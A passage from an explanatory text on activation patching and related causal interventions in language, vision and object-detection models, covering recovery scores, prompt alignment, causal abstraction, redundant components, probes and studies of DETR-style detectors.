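2. In the changed run, it reads "The managers" and the difference is −2. The experimenter stores the internal values.
3. In the patched run, it reads "The manager" again, but the experimenter overwrites one internal value with the stored one. The difference is now −1.5.

The effect of the patch, as a share of the gap between the two prompts, is

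(patched − original) / (changed − original) = (−1.5 − 3) / (−2 − 3) = 0.90.

The value at that place thus accounts for 90% of the gap. If patching another component gave a difference of 2.5, its share would be 0.10. Shares for different components need not add up to 1, because one component may pass on what another has computed.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes activation patching as a variant of causal mediation analysis, which studies how an effect travels through intermediate variables. Causal tracing, a well-known version from 2022, creates the changed run by adding random noise instead of using a second prompt.

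Swapping has an advantage over replacing a value with zero or an average, because the network did produce the swapped value. Its combination with the other values in the patched run may still be new, however. Mueller regards setting a value to zero as generally unprincipled unless zero is the component's default. Averaging can give a value the network never produces, such as the centre of a circle when the values of two neurons always lie on that circle.

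### Lining up two prompts

A language model has internal values for every token at every layer, so the experimenter must choose a position as well as a layer. For the prompts "The manager near the doors" and "The managers near the doors", the table shows how the share of the gap might vary, again with invented numbers.

| Position patched | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "manager" / "managers" | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
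| "doors" | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

Information about whether the subject is singular first appears at the subject's position. By layer 11, the model has copied this information to the last word, where it predicts the verb, and changing the values at the subject's position no longer affects that prediction. Someone who patched only "manager" at layer 11 would wrongly conclude that the subject was irrelevant. Testing every place takes a lot of computation because each combination of layer and position needs its own run, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out. A 1,000-token prompt and a 32-layer model would require 32,000 runs.

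The two prompts must also line up token by token. If the tokeniser splits "managers" into "manager" and "s", every later word in the changed prompt moves one position. Patching the third position would then put the value for "s" where the value for "near" belongs.

One solution is to choose words that split into the same number of tokens, and another is to pad the shorter text. In *MechIR*, Parry, Chen and colleagues (2025) study networks that rank documents for a search engine. To see how these networks respond to an extra search term, they add the term to a document and pad the original to the same length. They tried this on 1,000 texts. Several attention heads (units that move information between tokens) responded consistently in a network that reads the query and document together, mostly in the last layers, but no single head stood out in a network that reads them separately. Padding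 solves the alignment problem, but the padding token still replaces a missing word, and a model may respond to it.

The choice of contrast determines what the experiment can find. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, gave models prompts such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where "them" is a natural next word. In the changed prompt, "bike" replaces "sister", which makes "her" more likely. All prompts have the same length, and the researchers kept only those for which the model predicted a plural pronoun. They report three groups of heads: one links mentions of the same person, one identifies the people who form a group, and one selects the pronoun.

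But "sister" and "bike" also differ in whether they are alive. A head that responds only to this difference could show an effect without representing groups. Dang and colleagues therefore use a second contrast, in which "with" replaces "and". A head that shows an effect in both contrasts is more likely to process plurality.

Interventions inside the network can also separate a component's total effect on the output from its direct effect. Ordinary activation patching measures the total effect because it lets everything after the patched component change. Path patching isolates the direct effect by returning the later components to their original values. The same distinction applies after deleting a prompt word, when one can either regenerate the answer or hold its first part fixed.

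### Code that contradicts its comments

*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, July 2026) used patching to examine how language models read misleading code. The researchers wrote 45 short Python functions, each in three versions. In one, the code agrees with its names and comments. In another, a name or comment is wrong, for example "odd" in place of "even". In the third, the code itself differs, for example "1" in place of "0". Each change had to split into the same number of tokens in all four models studied.

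When the models had to predict a function's output, conflicts lowered their accuracy by 39.7 percentage points on average, and many wrong answers followed the misleading name or comment. The average drop doesn't measure how often such conflicts cause errors in practice, because the researchers selected conflicts that affected at least one of the models.

They then swapped internal values between the consistent and conflicting versions, in both directions, for 720 comparisons in total. They scored each swap by the share of the gap it closed, as in the manager example, and called this share "recovery".

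| Position | Median of the best recovery | Typical layer of the best recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Changed name, comment or code | 1.01 | about 2 |
| Influential tokens in between | 0.52 | 10–11 |
| Last token | 1.00 | 23–26 |

Three of the models have 32 layers and one has 28. The changed tokens and the last token would be expected to score highly, because swapping the changed tokens in the early layers is almost the same as swapping the prompts, and the model reads its answer from the last token in the late layers. The scores for the tokens in between are more informative. In half of the comparisons, at most one of these tokens reached a recovery of 0.3, the minimum the researchers set for calling a token influential. The information therefore seems to pass through a few places, although information spread thinly over many tokens would also fall below that minimum.

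Recovery can also be misleading when the two prompts produce nearly the same score. If the gap is only 0.05, a change of 0.04 counts as 80% recovery. Abdelsalam and colleagues therefore ran a check that excluded small gaps, with 0.10 as the main cut-off.

When the models wrote tests for the functions, the information passed through an additional stage. It appeared at a few prompt tokens around layers 8–10, then around layers 11–13 at tokens of the test that the model had already written, and finally where the model wrote the expected result. A misleading comment therefore acted partly through the model's own earlier words, just as "small" affected "seeds" through "hamster".

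### Testing a simpler causal model

Patching can show that a place in the network matters without showing what its values represent. Causal abstraction addresses this by comparing the network with a simpler causal model whose variables people understand. If the simpler model is right, it should predict what happens when the experimenter swaps internal values. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls such a swap an "interchange intervention" and proposes treating the term as a synonym for "activation patch."

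Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it adds the first two and stores their sum in a certain group of neurons. We run it on 4, 5 and 6 and record the values of those neurons. Then we run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the neurons' values with the recorded ones. If the group stores the sum of the first two numbers, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it stores only the first number, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Repeating this with many pairs of inputs shows how often each hypothesis predicts the output correctly.

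This is a stricter test than finding a large effect, since the swap should change the answer under both hypotheses. But someone has to propose the simpler model first. Mueller notes that when a hypothesis fails, the score doesn't show what is wrong with it, so it can be hard to improve if the network solves the task in an unfamiliar way. A hypothesis can also pass on all the inputs tested and fail on others.

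### Components that hide one another

Networks often contain several components that do similar work, and researchers can frequently remove parts with little loss of performance. As Mueller warns, removing one component at a time misses these redundant causes, just as removing one word at a time missed "dull" and "tedious" in the film review. Suppose either of two neurons can raise a third neuron's value from 0 to 0.95, and together they raise it to 1. Removing one lowers the value by only 0.05, while removing both lowers it by 1. A search that ignores effects below 0.1 would discard both neurons.

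Language models also show preemption. Researchers have found backup attention heads, which take over a task when the heads that normally do it are removed. Removing a backup head alone has little effect because the main head is still working. To find the backup, researchers have to remove the main head first and then search again.

Mueller recommends patching in both directions, a remedy that Heimersheim and Nanda proposed in 2024. Suppose components A and B are both active in the original run and both inactive in the changed run.

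| The output requires | Put one inactive value into the original run | Put one active value into the changed run |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B | No effect, so the test misses both | The output returns, so the test finds both |
| Both A and B | The output disappears, so the test finds both | No effect, so the test misses both |

The middle column tests necessity, and the right column tests sufficiency. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, associates the "either" case with putting changed values into the original run. The table suggests the reverse, because B still produces the output when only A is inactive.

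Using both directions can still miss components that matter. If the output requires "(A or B) and (C or D)", deactivating any one component in the original run has no effect, and neither does activating any one in the changed run. Finding them requires testing several components together. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and far more sets of three or more, so Mueller suggests greedy searches that build up a set step by step.

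### Effects that do not carry along a chain

Mueller also raises the problem that causal dependence need not pass along a chain. In a standard example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depended on the boulder and survival depended on ducking, but survival did not depend on the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger.

Something similar can happen in a network. Suppose neuron A activates neuron B, which adds 3 to the score for "is", and also activates neuron C, which subtracts 3. B depends on A and the score depends on B, but switching A off leaves the score unchanged. These two dependences do imply that the score depends on A if every path from A to the output passes through B and A can give B any of its possible values. Few single neurons meet these conditions. Together, all the values in a layer can form a bottleneck that every path passes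 through, but they are hard to interpret as a unit.

A circuit is a diagram of the components that produce a behaviour. If researchers include only components that affect the final output, they may leave out how the network builds an important intermediate result. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model that continues "1, 2, 3" with "4". An earlier study had found an internal feature that promotes the next item in a list, but its diagram showed nothing leading to that feature. Mueller repeated the analysis with the feature's activity as the outcome and found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. The analysis also found features for numbers in citations, which may reflect the sample texts rather than how the model counts. Including every local cause would soon make the diagram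 unreadable.

Mueller anticipates two replies. The first is that missing a few causes is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. But if networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the search will mostly miss causes of those kinds, and the resulting picture will be biased. The second reply is that the problem concerns all-or-nothing causes, while effects in networks are a matter of degree. Each of the two neurons in the example has a measurable effect of 0.05. Mueller answers that such effects may still be tiny, and that researchers usually discard effects below some threshold, which makes the causes all-or-nothing again.

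The second reply has some support. Mueller concedes that components usually add to one another's effects, and that nobody had yet demonstrated a group of fully interchangeable components, all active at once, in a large language model. But the lack of examples is weak evidence that no such groups exist, because tests of single components would not have found them. Backup heads are a real example of the related problem of preemption.

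### A network that counts squares

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) patched a 12-layer vision transformer that counts objects. A vision transformer divides an image into tiles and processes each as a token. An additional token, CLS, gathers information from the tiles, and the network computes its answer from this token. The images contained 1 to 10 black shapes that fitted the tiles exactly, and the network counted them without error.

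The researchers compared an image of two objects, A and B, with a copy from which they had removed B. They then swapped values between the two runs, one layer at a time:

| Value swapped | Layers at which the count changed |
|---|---|
| The tiles where B was present in one image and absent in the other | early |
| The tile of A, which was present in both images | middle |
| CLS | final |

The result for A is the most surprising. In the middle layers, swapping one picture of A for an identical one changed the count from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1, so A's token evidently already carried some information about the rest of the image.

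A single object's token did not carry the full count. Huang and Chang took an image of four objects and removed three squares, leaving a rectangle. Patching in the rectangle's token from the full image raised the count from 1 to 2 at some middle layers. Also patching in one square's token raised it to 3 at two layers, but no combination of the rectangle and two squares restored 4. They report the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images.

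They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the count from individual tokens. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly on object tokens, although patching these tokens changed the answer. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate on object tokens, but patching them had no effect. Probes could read the count from CLS with about 90% accuracy in the middle layers, before the layers where patching it changed the answer. A probe can therefore find information that the network doesn't use at that point, and miss information that it does use.

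Part of this mismatch arises because the probes had to distinguish ten counts, while the main patching experiment only had to shift the answer between 1 and 2. A token could carry enough information for the patching experiment but too little for the probes. Redundancy may also explain the result for CLS in the middle layers. Overwriting CLS there leaves the original information in the object tokens, and later layers can write it into CLS again. Patching CLS and the object tokens together would test this.

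### Patching in object detectors

Activation patching in object detectors is almost unexplored. There seems to be no published patching study of detection transformers such as DETR, or of detectors that take a text prompt, such as Grounding DINO. According to *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025), most patching studies deal with text-only models or narrow factual tasks. That paper patches models that combine images and text. When those that generate text fail to combine the two, it traces the failure to the middle and late layers where information passes between image and text. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* extends patching to models that control robots.

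Dreyer and colleagues intervened inside a detector by switching off dog features, which lowered YOLOv6's score for frisbees. The closest work on detection transformers, Zhang and Zhang's *Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders* (2026), deletes connections instead of swapping values. DETR's object queries, the slots that produce its boxes, exchange information through attention. *Not All Attention Is Equal* explains that a matching procedure assigns each annotated object to a different query during training, so the queries learn to specialise.

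For each of 710 images, Zhang and Zhang chose an object and found the two queries that fitted it best, measured by the probability of the correct class times the IoU. They then blocked information from the best query to the second-best at one layer. As a control, they cut the best query's connection to a query away from the object. They did this for DETR and DINO, a later detector of the same family.

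| Change compared with the control | DETR | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of the second-best query | +0.096 | +0.037 |
| Average fit over all objects, each keeping its original query | −0.006 | −0.009 |
| Average fit after matching queries to objects again | −0.002 (could be zero) | −0.007 |

Cutting the connection improved the box nearest to the intervention but made the whole set of boxes slightly worse. The connection may normally stop the second query from predicting a box for an object that already has one. Zhang and Zhang do not claim to have identified the mechanism, and their results apply only to the connections they selected. A gentler edit, swapping two attention weights instead of deleting one, had a different effect, but the two edits may not have been equally strong.

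For DETR, most of the average loss disappeared when the researchers matched queries to objects again. A patching study would also need a rule for matching queries to objects, because the same query can detect different objects in different images. Swapping the values of query 71 between two images could replace information about a frisbee with information about a dog. Tiles do line up between images of the same size, so a safer way to study how a dog helps a detector find a frisbee would be to swap the values at the dog's tiles between a photograph with the dog and a copy without it, then follow the frisbee's box, whichever query produces it.
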